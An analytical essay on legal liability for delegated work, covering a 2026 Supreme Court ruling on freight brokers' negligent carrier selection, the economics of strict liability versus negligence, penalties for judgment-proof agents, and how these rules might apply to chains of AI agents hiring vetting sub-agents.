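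Yosniel Varela-Mojena was hauling a shipment through Illinois for the carrier Caribe Transport II when he veered off course and hit a tractor-trailer stopped at the side of the road. Its driver, Shawn Montgomery, lost a leg and suffered other permanent injuries. C.H. Robinson, a large broker, had arranged the shipment. Montgomery sued Varela-Mojena, the carrier and the broker.

He claimed that C.H. Robinson had been negligent in hiring Caribe Transport. He alleged that the carrier had only a "conditional" safety rating from the federal trucking regulator, which had found problems with the qualifications and working hours of its drivers, the maintenance of its trucks, and its crash rate. Given that rating, he argued, the broker knew or should have known that hiring this carrier was reasonably likely to lead to crashes.

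This claim concerns the broker's own conduct, so it differs from vicarious liability for the carrier's wrongs. An outsider can also bring it. Montgomery had no contract with C.H. Robinson and had never asked it to do anything. The duty he relied on applies to anyone who hires a contractor for work that carries a risk of physical harm.

The trial court and the appeals court held that a federal statute of 1994 barred the claim, so they never decided whether the broker had been careless. The statute bars states from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes or services of carriers and brokers, with an exception for a state's authority to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Appeals courts elsewhere had disagreed about whether this exception covers claims against brokers, who neither own the trucks nor employ the drivers.

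On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously that federal law does not bar claims that a company failed to use ordinary care in choosing a carrier. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the duty to use such care concerns motor vehicles, most obviously the trucks that will carry the goods. The Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson was careless. It sent the case back for further proceedings, and Montgomery's account of the carrier's safety record remains an allegation.

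Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, agreed but thought the case was closer than Barrett's opinion suggested. Kavanaugh noted that federal rules require a broker to pick a registered carrier but set no other safety standard for the choice. Carriers are better placed than brokers to monitor their own trucks and drivers, and brokers often can't judge objectively which carriers are safer. But a broker may learn that a carrier is unsafe, and liability gives the broker a reason to act on that information.

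The concurrence describes two limits on that liability. A broker that acted reasonably and hired a reputable carrier should be able to defend itself. Injured people must also show proximate cause, meaning a close enough connection between the careless choice and the harm. If a broker ignored a carrier's bad brakes and the truck then crashed because a bridge collapsed, the broker would probably not be liable.

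Kavanaugh also conceded that lawsuits and insurance may cost brokers a good deal even when they win. These costs make the two rules more similar in practice. If each failure leads to a lawsuit that costs $5,000 to defend, a careful purchasing agent whose vetters fail on 2 percent of jobs still loses an average of $100 per job. It therefore has some reason to do more than the standard requires to prevent failures, as it would under strict liability, though the money goes to lawyers rather than to the people harmed.

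Brokers objected that they cannot do what the ruling requires. In Overdrive's *SCOTUS shocker*, a trucking magazine's report on the decision, the head of the brokers' trade association says the ruling "imposes an impossible task on brokers", who must now evaluate carriers that the government has already allowed on the road. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide, Inc. v. Miller*, a brief in an earlier case, argues that the government designed its carrier safety data for law enforcement and that the data are too flawed for comparing carriers. Both groups represent businesses that would rather not be liable. But if they are right about the data, a broker's checks will miss many unsafe carriers, and the penalty will mostly raise the price of freight.

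The standard of care is unsettled. The law firm Benesch, which represented the brokers' association in the case, says brokers are confused about how much diligence the law expects of them. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, expects brokers' obligations to vary with state law. A broker that arranges a trip through five states may have to guess which standard a jury will apply. Arlen and Kraakman note that such uncertainty can distort behaviour even when courts are right on average.

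Lawyers quickly advised brokers to change how they choose carriers. Hanson Bridgett (2026) recommended an immediate review of their selection processes, and Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) recommended that they document their vetting, adopt a reasonable selection policy, and ask carriers hard questions. That advice shows what lawyers expect courts to look for, but it is not evidence that brokers now turn away more unsafe carriers, because a broker could document its vetting and still hire much the same carriers as before.

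### When looking for failures raises the penalty

Strict liability has a different weakness, which is that it may discourage a delegator from looking for failures, because what it finds could be used against it. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, made this argument about companies and their employees' crimes. As Kraakman (1998) summarises it in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, closer monitoring lowers a company's expected liability by preventing some misconduct, but also raises it by making the company more likely to pay for the misconduct that still occurs, because outsiders may obtain what the company has found.

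Arlen and Kraakman give a numerical example that is easy to move to the vetting market. Suppose the purchasing agent uses many vetters, and every year five of their providers secretly switch to a cheaper model that approves a forged file. Each bad approval costs a client $10,000 and has a one-in-five chance of coming to light. If the purchasing agent spot-checks the approvals, only three providers risk the switch, and each bad approval has a one-in-two chance of coming to light. With a penalty of $F$ for each one discovered, the agent's expected penalties are

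$$5 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times F = F \quad \text{without spot checks}$$

$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times F = 1.5F \quad \text{with spot checks}$$

The agent pays more in expected penalties if it makes spot checks, even before counting what the checks cost. If they cost $8,000 a year, they are worth having, since they prevent $20,000 of losses. But no value of $F$ will make the agent carry them out, and a larger penalty only strengthens its reason not to. Spot checks reduce the expected penalty only if they cut the number of failures by a larger factor than they raise the chance of detection. Here they cut failures by a factor of 1.67 but raise the chance of detection by a factor of 2.5.

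Strict liability can discourage a purchasing agent from looking for failures it is liable for, but this affects supervision much more than screening. Testing a new vetter on old files can keep a bad vetter out without exposing any failure for which the purchasing agent is already liable. Arlen and Kraakman therefore think strict liability works for screening but goes wrong for monitoring, investigation and reporting. Screening can sometimes expose past failures too, though. A purchasing agent deciding whether to rehire a vetter might want to re-examine last year's approvals, which are the most relevant evidence it could get. If it finds three forged certificates, it learns something useful about the vetter but also creates evidence of three failures of its own. Under strict liability, it may prefer to rely on the vetter's reputation.

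A delegator that finds a failure also has a reason to keep quiet, because it will certainly pay if it reports the failure and otherwise will pay only if somebody else finds out. That reason is weaker when an early report can still prevent the harm. Suppose the purchasing agent discovers the forgery before anyone installs the valves, when replacing them would cost $5,000, while a leak would cost $40,000. If its penalty equals the client's actual loss, silence is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay for the leak is below 12.5 percent. The delegator has the most reason to hide harm that has already happened and that few people would trace to the vetting.

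Vicarious liability can produce a related kind of concealment. Kraakman describes an argument by the economists Chu and Qian that when employers are liable only if an employee was negligent, the employer often holds the best evidence of that negligence and may defeat the claim by withholding it. If the purchasing agent were liable only when a vetter did something wrong, it could likewise escape liability by deleting the log that shows the vetter skipped half the file. Making the agent liable for every failure would give it less reason to delete the log, since the client would no longer have to prove that the vetter did anything wrong.

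### Lower penalties for supervising and reporting

Negligence rules avoid Arlen's problem, because a delegator that supervises properly owes nothing for the failures it uncovers. But they give up the advantages strict liability has in encouraging unseen precautions and in guiding the decision to delegate. Arlen and Kraakman therefore combine the two, so that a company pays something for every failure and much more if it did not monitor, investigate and report as it should.

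They set the lower penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection when the company supervises properly. In the vetting example, this is $10,000 divided by one half, or $20,000. One option for the higher penalty is the harm divided by the chance of detection without supervision, which is $10,000 divided by one fifth, or $50,000. The purchasing agent's expected costs for the year, including $8,000 for any spot checks, are as follows.

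| Penalty per discovered failure | Cost without spot checks | Cost with spot checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always $20,000 | $20,000 | $38,000 |
| Always $50,000 | $50,000 | $83,000 |
| $50,000, cut to $20,000 for supervising and reporting | $50,000 | $38,000 |

Only the reduced penalty makes spot checks cheaper for the agent than skipping them. Under that penalty, the agent's costs equal the full costs of its business, which are $50,000 in client losses without spot checks, or $38,000 with them ($30,000 in losses and $8,000 for the checks). The agent still has a reason to choose its vetters well, because each remaining failure costs the agent, on average, as much as it costs the client.

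The reduction also affects whether the agent reports a failure. Suppose the agent has found a failure that somebody else has an 80 percent chance of discovering too. With a fixed penalty of $20,000, reporting costs $20,000 and staying silent costs $16,000 on average, so the agent hides the failure. With the two-level penalty, reporting still costs $20,000, but staying silent forfeits the reduction and costs $40,000 on average.

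A further difficulty is that spot checks deter the providers only if they believe in them. Once they do, the purchasing agent can save $8,000 by announcing spot checks and not carrying any out. Three providers still cheat, each with a one-in-five chance of discovery, and the agent loses its reduction. With a higher penalty of $50,000 it expects to pay

$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \$50{,}000 = \$30{,}000$$

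which is less than the $38,000 it would pay by keeping its promise. The providers can work this out too, and may stop believing the announcement. Arlen and Kraakman recognise that the higher penalty must rise in such cases. In this example it would have to exceed about $63,300 before the agent would rather make the checks than pretend to.

A simpler remedy would be to forbid using a delegator's own findings against it. Arlen and Kraakman doubt this would work, because few companies would hand over evidence of misconduct and trust the authorities to ignore it. Some US states instead let companies keep environmental audits secret from everyone. This protects companies that look for violations, but it also keeps the evidence from being used against the employees responsible, so they have less to fear from an audit.

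The two-level penalty still requires somebody to judge whether the supervision was good enough, and the difficulty of that judgment is what makes negligence rules unreliable. Kraakman reports an objection by Fischel and Sykes that judges will inevitably make mistakes in applying the standard, which will push total liability above the harm. He answers that the lower penalty can be reduced to compensate. That is possible in principle, but it requires an estimate of how often judges are wrong. A delegator may also abandon supervision if it fears losing the whole reduction over one lapse in reporting, so Arlen and Kraakman often favour a partial reduction for each duty it performs.

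US sentencing rules for companies have worked broadly this way since 1991, with lower fines for companies that had compliance programmes or reported offences. Arlen and Kraakman consider the incentives in those rules inadequate, so the rules are little evidence that the idea works in practice.

### Choosing AI agents

The valve case is more complicated because a piece of software chose the vetter. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines how existing law, mainly American, might apply to agents built on large language models. It treats the person or company that delegates to the first AI agent as the principal. A principal that picks an AI agent without reasonable care can face a claim for negligent selection. If that agent then picks other AI agents for parts of the task, Gabison and Xian think a claim for negligent supervision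 is more likely. The principal's fault would then lie in how it monitored or controlled the first agent.

If the leaking valves injured a visitor, the manufacturer could therefore face questions about two decisions. The first is its choice of purchasing agent, including whether it tried the software on a few small orders before trusting it with safety parts. The second is how much freedom it gave the software to hire. It could have limited the software to approved vetters, or required a trial with known forgeries before each new hire. A court that looked only for reasonable supervision might never ask whether this particular vetter was a sensible choice.

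That may be a workable way to get checking done. A company can write the trial requirement into the purchasing agent's instructions once, and the agent can then apply it to every vetter. But this leaves the company to decide how much checking is enough, and under a negligence rule it has no reason to require more than a court would.

Gabison and Xian add that a principal can be liable for assigning a task carelessly but usually not for assigning too many tasks. This could matter more for AI agents than for human ones, because software can easily delegate a large number of tasks. If a purchasing agent placed a thousand vetting jobs a month with qualified vetters that fail 2 percent of the time, about twenty jobs would fail each month and no delegator would pay for them. Under strict liability, the delegator would pay for each failure, and some of the jobs might then not be worth delegating.

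Nobody yet knows what a court would regard as reasonable care in choosing a vetting agent. Baxi's certificates don't measure capability, so if a court treated one as enough, a delegator wouldn't have to find out whether the vetter can recognise a forgery. The brokers' association would like a similar rule for choosing carriers, under which federal registration would be enough.

Evidence of care could be better than it is in freight. A broker's telephone call to a carrier leaves little record, whereas a purchasing agent can record every test file, every answer and which version of the vetter gave it. If the provider keeps that version, an expert can rerun the trial after a failure and see whether the test was serious. But software can also produce a thorough-looking vetting report for every candidate with almost no effort, so a court that rewarded paperwork would encourage many such reports.

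Without good records, the choice between strict liability and negligence may make little difference. Gabison and Xian observe that when a system is too complex or opaque for a court to reconstruct what went wrong, the court may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which brings a negligence rule close to strict liability. A purchasing agent that had tested its vetting agent carefully but could not prove it would then be as liable as one that had done no testing.

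Good records also make penalty reductions more practical, since the purchasing agent can use a log to show that it mixed known forgeries into the month's files. Under Baxi's proposal, however, the contract may have closed and the agent may have its deposit back before it finds a real forgery. It would then have no penalty to reduce or to fear from reporting the forgery, but it would also have had little reason to look for one. Keeping part of the deposit for a year would give the agent a reason to look, but it could then lose money by reporting what it found, unless an early report entitled it to most of the money back.

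## When the delegator or the sub-agent cannot pay

So far we have assumed that the purchasing agent has enough money to pay its penalty. Real delegators and sub-agents often don't. This matters because the main economic reason for holding a delegator liable is that its sub-agent may be unable to pay.

### When it makes no difference who pays

Suppose an agent can vet carefully or carelessly. Careful vetting costs it $300 per job and fails 2 percent of the time, while careless vetting costs it $100 and fails 30 percent of the time. Each failure costs the client $10,000, the penalty is the same amount, and every failure is detected.

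If the law makes the vetter pay the penalties, a careful vetter needs a fee of at least $500 to break even, with $300 covering the work and $200 the expected penalties. A careless vetter needs at least $3,100. The purchasing agent takes the lower offer and so gets careful vetting without checking either vetter.

If the purchasing agent is legally liable for the penalty, it can ask for an indemnity, a contract term that requires the vetter to repay the penalty. A careful vetter then asks for $500 and the other kind asks for $3,100, as before. The purchasing agent can instead bear the penalty itself, pay a careful vetter $300 and expect to lose $200, so careful vetting costs it $500 under every arrangement.

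Kornhauser (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability*, shows when holding an enterprise liable leads to the same level of care as holding the person who acts for it liable. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, explains the equivalence through contracts. If the agent can pay every judgment in full, the two parties can agree to divide the loss the same way whichever of them is liable. Pommey (2020), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, proves a version of this result that holds even when the principal cannot observe how careful the agent is.

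The result depends on several assumptions:

- the sub-agent can pay any penalty it might owe, from its own assets or through insurance;
- the parties can negotiate and enforce an indemnity cheaply;
- the total penalty is the same whoever pays it;
- vetters know how often they fail, so that their prices reveal it.

The last assumption is doubtful for AI agents, which may be incompetent without knowing it. A vetter that wrongly believes it can spot forgeries will offer to work for $500 and sign the indemnity. The purchasing agent then has no reason to check the vetter, because it will repay every penalty. The client gets its money back, but the failures still happen.

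The assumption about enforcement is doubtful in nearly every case. Sykes cites legal research from the 1940s and 1950s suggesting that employers very rarely use their right to recover damages from employees. A lawsuit may cost more than it brings in, especially if the employee has few assets.

### A sub-agent with little to lose

An agent is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay its penalty in full. The table shows what happens to the two vetters' prices when the law holds only the vetter liable and the vetter can lose no more than it owns.

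| Vetter's assets | Lowest fee, careful vetter | Lowest fee, careless vetter | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | $3,100 | Careful |
| $1,000 | $320 | $400 | Careful |
| $500 | $310 | $250 | Careless |
| $0 | $300 | $100 | Careless |

Careful work costs $200 more and lowers the chance of failure by 28 percentage points, so it is worth doing only if a failure would cost the vetter more than $200 ÷ 0.28, or about $714. A vetter with $1,000 to lose is careful, even though it could repay only a tenth of the client's loss. If vetters have less than $714 to lose, the careless ones win the business.

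When vetters have only $500, 30 percent of jobs fail, and each failure leaves the client $9,500 short. The purchasing agent and the vetter together avoid paying an average of $2,850 per job, so Sykes points out that they may choose to leave the agent poor and uninsured. The low price also attracts too much business, since the $250 fee covers only a small part of the full $3,100 cost of careless vetting.

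A client that understood all this could offer $2,850 less for the work. Sykes finds that when customers know how careful and solvent every agent is, an agent's inability to pay is no longer much of a reason to hold the principal liable. But the manufacturer in the valve case may not have known that a vetting agent existed, let alone how much money it had.

### What charging the delegator achieves

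A purchasing agent that is liable for the full $10,000 and can pay it would rather hire a careful vetter for $300 than a careless one for $100, because the careless one brings $3,000 in expected penalties. The agent still has to find out which vetters are careful, or make the one it hires take care.

Sykes thinks holding the principal liable works best when the principal can easily observe the agent's care. The principal can then order the agent to take precautions and withhold its fee if it doesn't. Because the agent is certain to lose the fee if it disobeys, even a modest fee is enough to persuade it. If the principal sees only whether the job failed, it has to base rewards and penalties on the outcome, and a penalty has little effect on an agent that is already losing everything it has.

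Repeat business helps because it gives a vetter more to lose than its savings. A vetter that expects to earn $50 in profit on each of twenty future jobs has another $1,000 at stake. A court usually cannot take that money, because bankruptcy protects a debtor's later earnings, but the purchasing agent can take its business elsewhere. The threat of losing business would work less well if the vetter's provider could offer the same software under a new name.

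Making the principal liable can also make an agent less careful. Sykes explains that liability makes hiring more expensive, so principals may pay their agents less, and an agent with a smaller fee has less to lose by failing. Kornhauser objected that a principal able to cut the fee would already have done so. Sykes replies that this is true only if agents have no bargaining power and there is an unlimited supply of them at the going rate. Even so, he expects the effect to be small. Liable principals may also switch to agents with more assets because they can penalise those agents more heavily. Some of the checking that a penalty prompts may therefore be about whether the vetter has money.

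Pommey asks how a regulator should divide a fixed fine between a principal and an agent that might be unable to pay. Suppose the fine is $10,000 and the agent has $1,000. If the agent's share is 10 percent, it pays $1,000 and the principal pays $9,000, so the fine is paid in full. If the agent's share is half, it still pays only $1,000 and the principal pays $5,000, for a total of $6,000. If the agent's share is the whole fine, it pays $1,000 and the principal pays nothing.

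The principal designs the agent's contract with this smaller total in mind, so it asks the agent for less care. Pommey concludes that the regulator should impose the whole fine on the principal. Fining the agent first works equally well, provided the principal must always pay whatever the agent can't. The purchasing agent could therefore act as the vetter's guarantor, and the client would not have to choose between them.

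The conclusion has limits, because a principal that expects to lose money under the full fine will drop the activity, and one with too few assets can't pay the fine. If the agent has the bargaining power to dictate terms but can't be paid after a failure, it will demand a large bonus for success, which can make it more careful than the harm justifies.

The advice changes when both parties take precautions and both may be unable to pay. Pommey models two partners who can decide which of them will hold the money if an accident happens. If the regulator fines mainly one partner, they can leave the money with the other. The best policy is then to split the fine roughly equally, with more on the partner that has more assets. A purchasing agent and a vetter that both do checks may be more like these partners than like a principal and its employee, particularly if both are small firms.

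Kraakman reports a related warning from Shavell that, outside large enterprises, there is no natural presumption about which party is richer. For example, a small purchasing agent may well hire a vetter that belongs to a large software company. Penalizing only the purchasing agent would then burden the party less able to pay.

### When care is expensive to buy

Even a delegator that can pay in full may not buy enough care. Suppose the vetter has no assets but can wait for its fee, and the purchasing agent can't see how it works. The purchasing agent can then make the vetter careful only by paying it for success. The payment has to be at least $714, or the vetter will do better by being careless, which saves it $200. A careful vetter succeeds 98 percent of the time, so it collects $700 on average for work that costs it $300.

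Economists call the extra $400 an information rent, a surplus that an agent earns because the principal can't observe something. Schweizer (2011), in *Vicarious Liability and the Intensity Principle*, stresses that this rent only moves money from one party to another, but the principal treats it as a cost. In the example, careful vetting is worth its real cost whenever a failure does more than $714 of harm. But the purchasing agent pays $700 for careful vetting and $100 for careless vetting, so with a penalty equal to the harm, it buys careful vetting only if the harm exceeds $600 ÷ 0.28, or about $2,143. If the harm is between those two amounts, the client gets careless vetting even though the purchasing agent is liable for the full harm.

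Each dollar the vetter can forfeit reduces the rent by a dollar, so the rent disappears if it can forfeit $400. The purchasing agent can also pay for monitoring to catch a vetter that cuts corners. Perfect monitoring would remove the rent, but monitoring uses up real resources.

Schweizer also finds that excusing the principal whenever the agent took the required care can produce a wider range of care levels than strict liability can, because meeting the standard removes the whole penalty at once. Unlike negligent selection, this rule depends on how well the vetter worked. Here it lowers the threshold only slightly, from $2,143 to $2,000.

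The problem is worse when the principal is short of money. Suppose a failure does $10,000 of harm but the purchasing agent has only $1,500. Careful vetting costs it $730 in total ($700 plus an expected loss of $30), while careless vetting costs $550 ($100 plus an expected loss of $450), so it chooses careless vetting.

### A delegator with little to lose

The same limit applies to checking. If the delegator's wealth is $W$, the earlier condition for checking becomes

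$$d\,\min(L, W)\,(b-g)\,q(1-q) > c$$

In the original example, the purchasing agent checks a sub-agent before hiring it only if the penalty for failure is at least $3,348. An agent with only $3,000 can't lose that much, so neither a $5,000 penalty nor a $5 million one will make it check. For the same reason, raising the penalty to make up for undetected failures doesn't help.

A delegator may also be able to pay for one failed job but not for many at once. Suppose a purchasing agent with $50,000 has placed a hundred jobs with the same vetter, and a flaw in the vetter's model spoils thirty of them. At $10,000 per failure, the agent owes $300,000. The first five failures would take all its money, so the possibility of another twenty-five gave it no further reason to check the vetter.

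Some delegators deliberately keep too little money to pay the penalty. A trading company that would owe $10,000 per failure could set up a subsidiary with $500 and have it take the client's orders and hire the vetters. If only the subsidiary is liable, the rest of the company's money is safe. This could be even easier with software, if the program that collects the penalty can reach only the purchasing agent's own wallet. A court that treated the company running the software as the delegator would not be limited to the money in that wallet.

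Companies do seem to arrange their business this way. Pommey cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, which found that large firms tend to buy hazardous inputs from small firms with few assets.

In much of the law, a company can avoid liability without using a subsidiary, because it is liable for harm caused by its employees but generally not by independent contractors. Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue in *Beyond Master-Servant* that this exemption encourages organisations to hire judgment-proof contractors. They add that it discourages organisations from controlling the people who work for them, even where direct control would be the best way to prevent harm, because control turns a contractor into an employee. Under such a rule, a purchasing agent would benefit from hiring a vetting agent that cannot pay damages and leaving it unsupervised.

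However, according to *Liability and organizational choice*, contractors with few assets take too little care, and this can create more liability than hiring them avoids. That could happen if some of the loss still reaches the firm that hired them. Suppose each failure also costs the purchasing agent $1,500 in lost business. A careless vetter with $500 in assets then costs the agent $700 per job, counting the fee and the business it expects to lose, while a careful vetter that can pay in full costs it $530.

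### What parent companies did when their liability shrank

Researchers can use a 1998 US Supreme Court decision to test whether this kind of liability changes behaviour. The federal Superfund law makes the "owners or operators" of contaminated land pay to clean it up, and a major cleanup costs $43 million on average. If a subsidiary owned the land and couldn't pay, the government could try to make its parent company pay as an operator. Appeals courts in some regions allowed this when the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to do so. Courts elsewhere allowed it only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. In the 1998 case, *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broad tests and held that a parent is an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

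Parent companies in the first group of regions therefore gained protection from a liability that those in the second group had never really faced. Akey and Appel (2021) compared the two groups in *The Limits of Limited Liability* and found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parents had gained protection.

Akey and Appel's data cover 1994 to 2003 and come from the reports that plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The sample has 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The main comparison is between plants that belong to the same parent, or release the same chemical, but are in different regions. They looked at ground pollution, which is what Superfund mostly deals with.

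The other findings fit the theory. Plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, while output and employment hardly moved, so the extra pollution probably came from weaker prevention. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit scores, where a parent was most likely to have to pay. Plants without a parent company showed no change, so a regional economic shock is an unlikely explanation. Subsidiaries also became about one percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, compared with an average of 4.3 percent.

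The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. More than four-fifths of the observations record no ground pollution, and the main estimates use the logarithm of one plus the pounds released. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, show that estimates of this type have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign. Akey and Appel also report a simpler test of whether a plant released any of a given chemical into the ground. The probability of a release rose by about 3 percentage points for plants with publicly traded parents and by about 0.8 points for all plants, but the 0.8-point rise is not statistically reliable once the test allows for trends within industries.

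The study supports the claim that a solvent party takes more care over an insolvent party's work when it may have to pay for the damage. It provides little evidence about how a delegator chooses a new sub-agent, because the companies in the study already owned their subsidiaries.

Evidence from corporate structure supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. Lee and Bansal (2024) found that one more layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 percent higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is only a correlation, which could arise because companies place the plants that already pollute most furthest from the parent.

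After *Bestfoods*, a parent company is still safer if it stays out of its subsidiary's operations, which is the incentive that Arlen and MacLeod criticise. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (2026), a client note from the law firm Verrill, describes a case under a different statute, the Clean Air Act. A federal court in Michigan held three parent companies liable for $120 million over a coke plant that their subsidiary owned. The note presents the case as a warning to parents that go beyond normal oversight. A delegator that took similar advice would supervise its sub-agents less.

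### Holding money back

The cheapest remedy is to delay payment. Suppose again that the vetters have $500 each, and that the law charges only the vetter. If an escrow service holds the fee until the work has proved sound, a vetter that fails loses its fee as well as its savings. A careful vetter now needs a fee of about $316 and a careless one about $357, so the careful one gets the job. Nobody has to put up new money, but the vetter has to cover its costs while it waits.

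A fee is usually much smaller than the harm from a failure, so a client may also want collateral, which is money the agent deposits in advance and forfeits if it fails. The demonstration code for Baxi's proposal uses collateral, and blockchain networks such as Polkadot require a stake for a similar reason. The agent loses the deposit even if it owns nothing else, and nobody has to pursue it for payment.

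The cost of collateral depends on how long it stays locked up. In the original example, checking was worth $372.50 per job after paying for the checks. If money costs the purchasing agent 10 percent a year, a $10,000 deposit uses up that gain in about four and a half months. A $3,500 deposit is just enough to make the agent check and costs $350 a year, so it is barely worthwhile if a forged certificate takes a year to discover. It would also leave the client $6,500 short after a failure. Deposits are therefore much better suited to tasks whose failures are discovered within days than to buying valves.

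An agent can spread the cost by using one deposit for many jobs, but this weakens the incentive, because after the first failure there is nothing left to forfeit. With ten jobs and a single $10,000 deposit, checking every vetter lowers the chance of losing the deposit from 55 to 18 percent. That is worth about $3,630, more than the $1,875 the checks cost. With fifty jobs, checking lowers the chance from 98 to 64 percent. That is worth about $3,450, but the checks cost $9,375, so the agent skips them.

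A minimum asset requirement is less wasteful because the agent can keep using the assets in its business. It is also less secure, because the owner can withdraw the money before a failure comes to light, or other creditors may have a prior claim on it. Somebody therefore has to keep checking that the assets are there. Both remedies exclude good agents that are poor. A client can exclude fewer of them by requiring only enough to make careful work worthwhile, about $714 in the vetting example, but it will then recover little after a failure.

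### When insurance helps

Insurance lets an agent cover a large loss without owning or depositing the full amount. Sykes notes that a principal can often buy it more cheaply than its agents can, because one policy covers many agents and so gives the insurer a ready-made pool of risks. But agents with little money, which need insurance most, have the least reason to buy it. A purchasing agent that has $500 and hires without vetting loses an average of $38 per job, so it won't pay hundreds of dollars to insure against that loss. The client or the law would have to require a policy.

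The insurance terms determine whether a delegator still runs checks. The table uses the original example, in which checks cost $187.50 per job and lower the chance of a $10,000 loss from 7.6 to 2 percent. Premiums equal the insurer's expected claims.

| Policy | Delegator's cost without checks | Delegator's cost with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover, $760 premium for everyone | $760 | $947.50 |
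| Full cover, premium cut to $200 with proof of checks | $760 | $387.50 |
| Delegator pays the first $4,000 of each loss, $456 premium | $760 | $723.50 |

Full cover at a flat price removes the delegator's incentive to check. The client gets compensation for every failure, but failures are as common as if there were no liability. A discount for checking restores the incentive if the discount is larger than the cost of the checks. The insurer then needs evidence that the checks were serious, much as a court does under a negligence rule. The insurer is better placed than a court because it loses its own money if it accepts a sham trial as proof, and it can refuse cover before anything goes wrong.

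Leaving part of each loss with the delegator also works, and the insurer doesn't have to see the checks. But that part has to exceed $3,348, so this kind of policy does little for a purchasing agent with only $500. The insurer could instead raise the premium after each failure, so that the delegator pays the penalty from future earnings. But the operator may be able to avoid the higher premium by closing the agent's account and opening another, which also weakens the threat to withhold repeat business.

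Compulsory insurance with a discount for checking gives a delegator with almost no assets an incentive to check that it would otherwise lack. The purchasing agent with $500 in assets never checks when it is uninsured. Under the insurance, checking saves it $372.50 per job, because the insurer charges it now for a later loss that it could not have paid.

The insurer must also be able to pay. Insurance works well when losses are independent, so the number of claims stays roughly the same each year. If many vetting agents run on the same base model and a new style of forgery deceives all of them, the claims will arrive together. An insurer that has priced each policy correctly could still run out of money and be unable to compensate its customers' clients.

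## Liability along a chain of several delegations

Suppose the vetting agent in the valve case hires another AI agent, a document examiner, to tell genuine test certificates from forged ones, and the examiner passes a forgery. The purchasing agent chose the vetter, and the vetter chose the examiner. The manufacturer may not have heard of either the vetter or the examiner. A liability rule could hold any or all of the three agents liable, and this determines which of them have a reason to check.

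### Three ways to charge a chain

Suppose the examiners resemble the vetters in the original example, so choosing one carefully costs $187.50 on average and cuts the chance of failure from 7.6 to 2 percent. They all charge the same fee because none of them knows whether it is qualified. A failure again costs the client $10,000 and is always detected. Choosing carefully is worthwhile for the vetter only if a failure would cost it at least $3,348. The purchasing agent and the vetter can each pay $10,000, but the examiner has only $1,000.

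| Rule | Purchasing agent loses | Vetter loses | Examiner loses | Total | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single liability: only the purchasing agent pays | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | 7.6% |
| Stepwise liability: each agent pays the one above it and recovers from the one below | $0 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | 2% |
| Stacked liability: every agent pays in full | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $21,000 | 2% |

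Under single liability, the vetter loses nothing when the examiner fails, so it hires the first examiner it finds. The purchasing agent would pay the vetter $187.50 per job to choose carefully, since this would reduce its own expected penalties by $560. But the purchasing agent has to know that the vetter uses an examiner and be able to confirm that the vetter ran the checks.

Under stepwise liability, the purchasing agent pays the client and claims the money from the vetter, which gets only $1,000 back from the examiner. The vetter checks because it bears the remaining $9,000. If the examiner could repay more than about $6,652, the vetter would bear too little of the loss to keep checking, as with any generous indemnity. The purchasing agent also has a reason to check, although it mainly needs to know whether the vetter has $10,000.

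Stacked liability makes the vetter just as careful, but the penalties total more than twice the harm, and would total $30,000 if the examiner could pay in full. With careful selection, the three agents together expect to spend $607.50 per job on checks and penalties, while the true cost is $387.50. They may therefore turn down worthwhile jobs, as they would under any excessive penalty.

Stacking can also keep work away from the agent that does it best. Suppose the vetter already knows a qualified examiner that fails 2 percent of the time and can pay the penalty in full. The vetter could do the work itself at the same cost and would fail 2.5 percent of the time. Delegating would prevent $50 of expected loss. But the vetter owes $10,000 for a failure either way, and the examiner adds $200 to its fee to cover its own expected penalty. The vetter therefore expects to pay $400 if it delegates,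 half in penalties and half in extra fees, and $250 in penalties if it keeps the work.

Stacking still has an advantage. If a rule split the $10,000 equally, the vetter would have $3,333 to lose, which is $15 too little to make it check. One $10,000 penalty can't give several agents a full incentive when each can prevent a failure by precautions that the others can't see. A compromise is to let the client claim the whole loss from any agent in the chain but collect it only once. This protects the client if one agent can't pay, and it doesn't multiply the penalty, but it also doesn't give every agent a full incentive.

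### One agent without money

Stepwise liability depends on every agent being able to pay the one above it. Suppose the vetter has only $3,000, and so has too little to lose to check examiners. The chance of failure then rises from 2 to 7.6 percent. After each failure, the purchasing agent recovers $4,000, made up of the vetter's $3,000 and the examiner's $1,000, and bears the other $6,000 of the loss itself.

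The purchasing agent can fix this cheaply if it can observe what the vetter does. Careful selection costs the vetter $187.50 and saves it $168, so a bonus of $20 per job is enough to make it worthwhile. The purchasing agent gains $336 in return. If the vetter had no money, the bonus would have to cover the whole $187.50, which is still less than the purchasing agent would gain.

An agent with little money can also shield a rich one further down the chain from liability. Suppose the examiner belongs to a large company that has promised to repay whatever the vetter actually pays out. If the vetter has only $500, it can pay out and reclaim no more than that. The purchasing agent then loses $9,500, while the company whose software made the mistake loses only $500. A direct claim against the examiner would solve the problem, but the purchasing agent has no contract with it, so somebody would have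 had to write that claim into the vetter's contract in advance.

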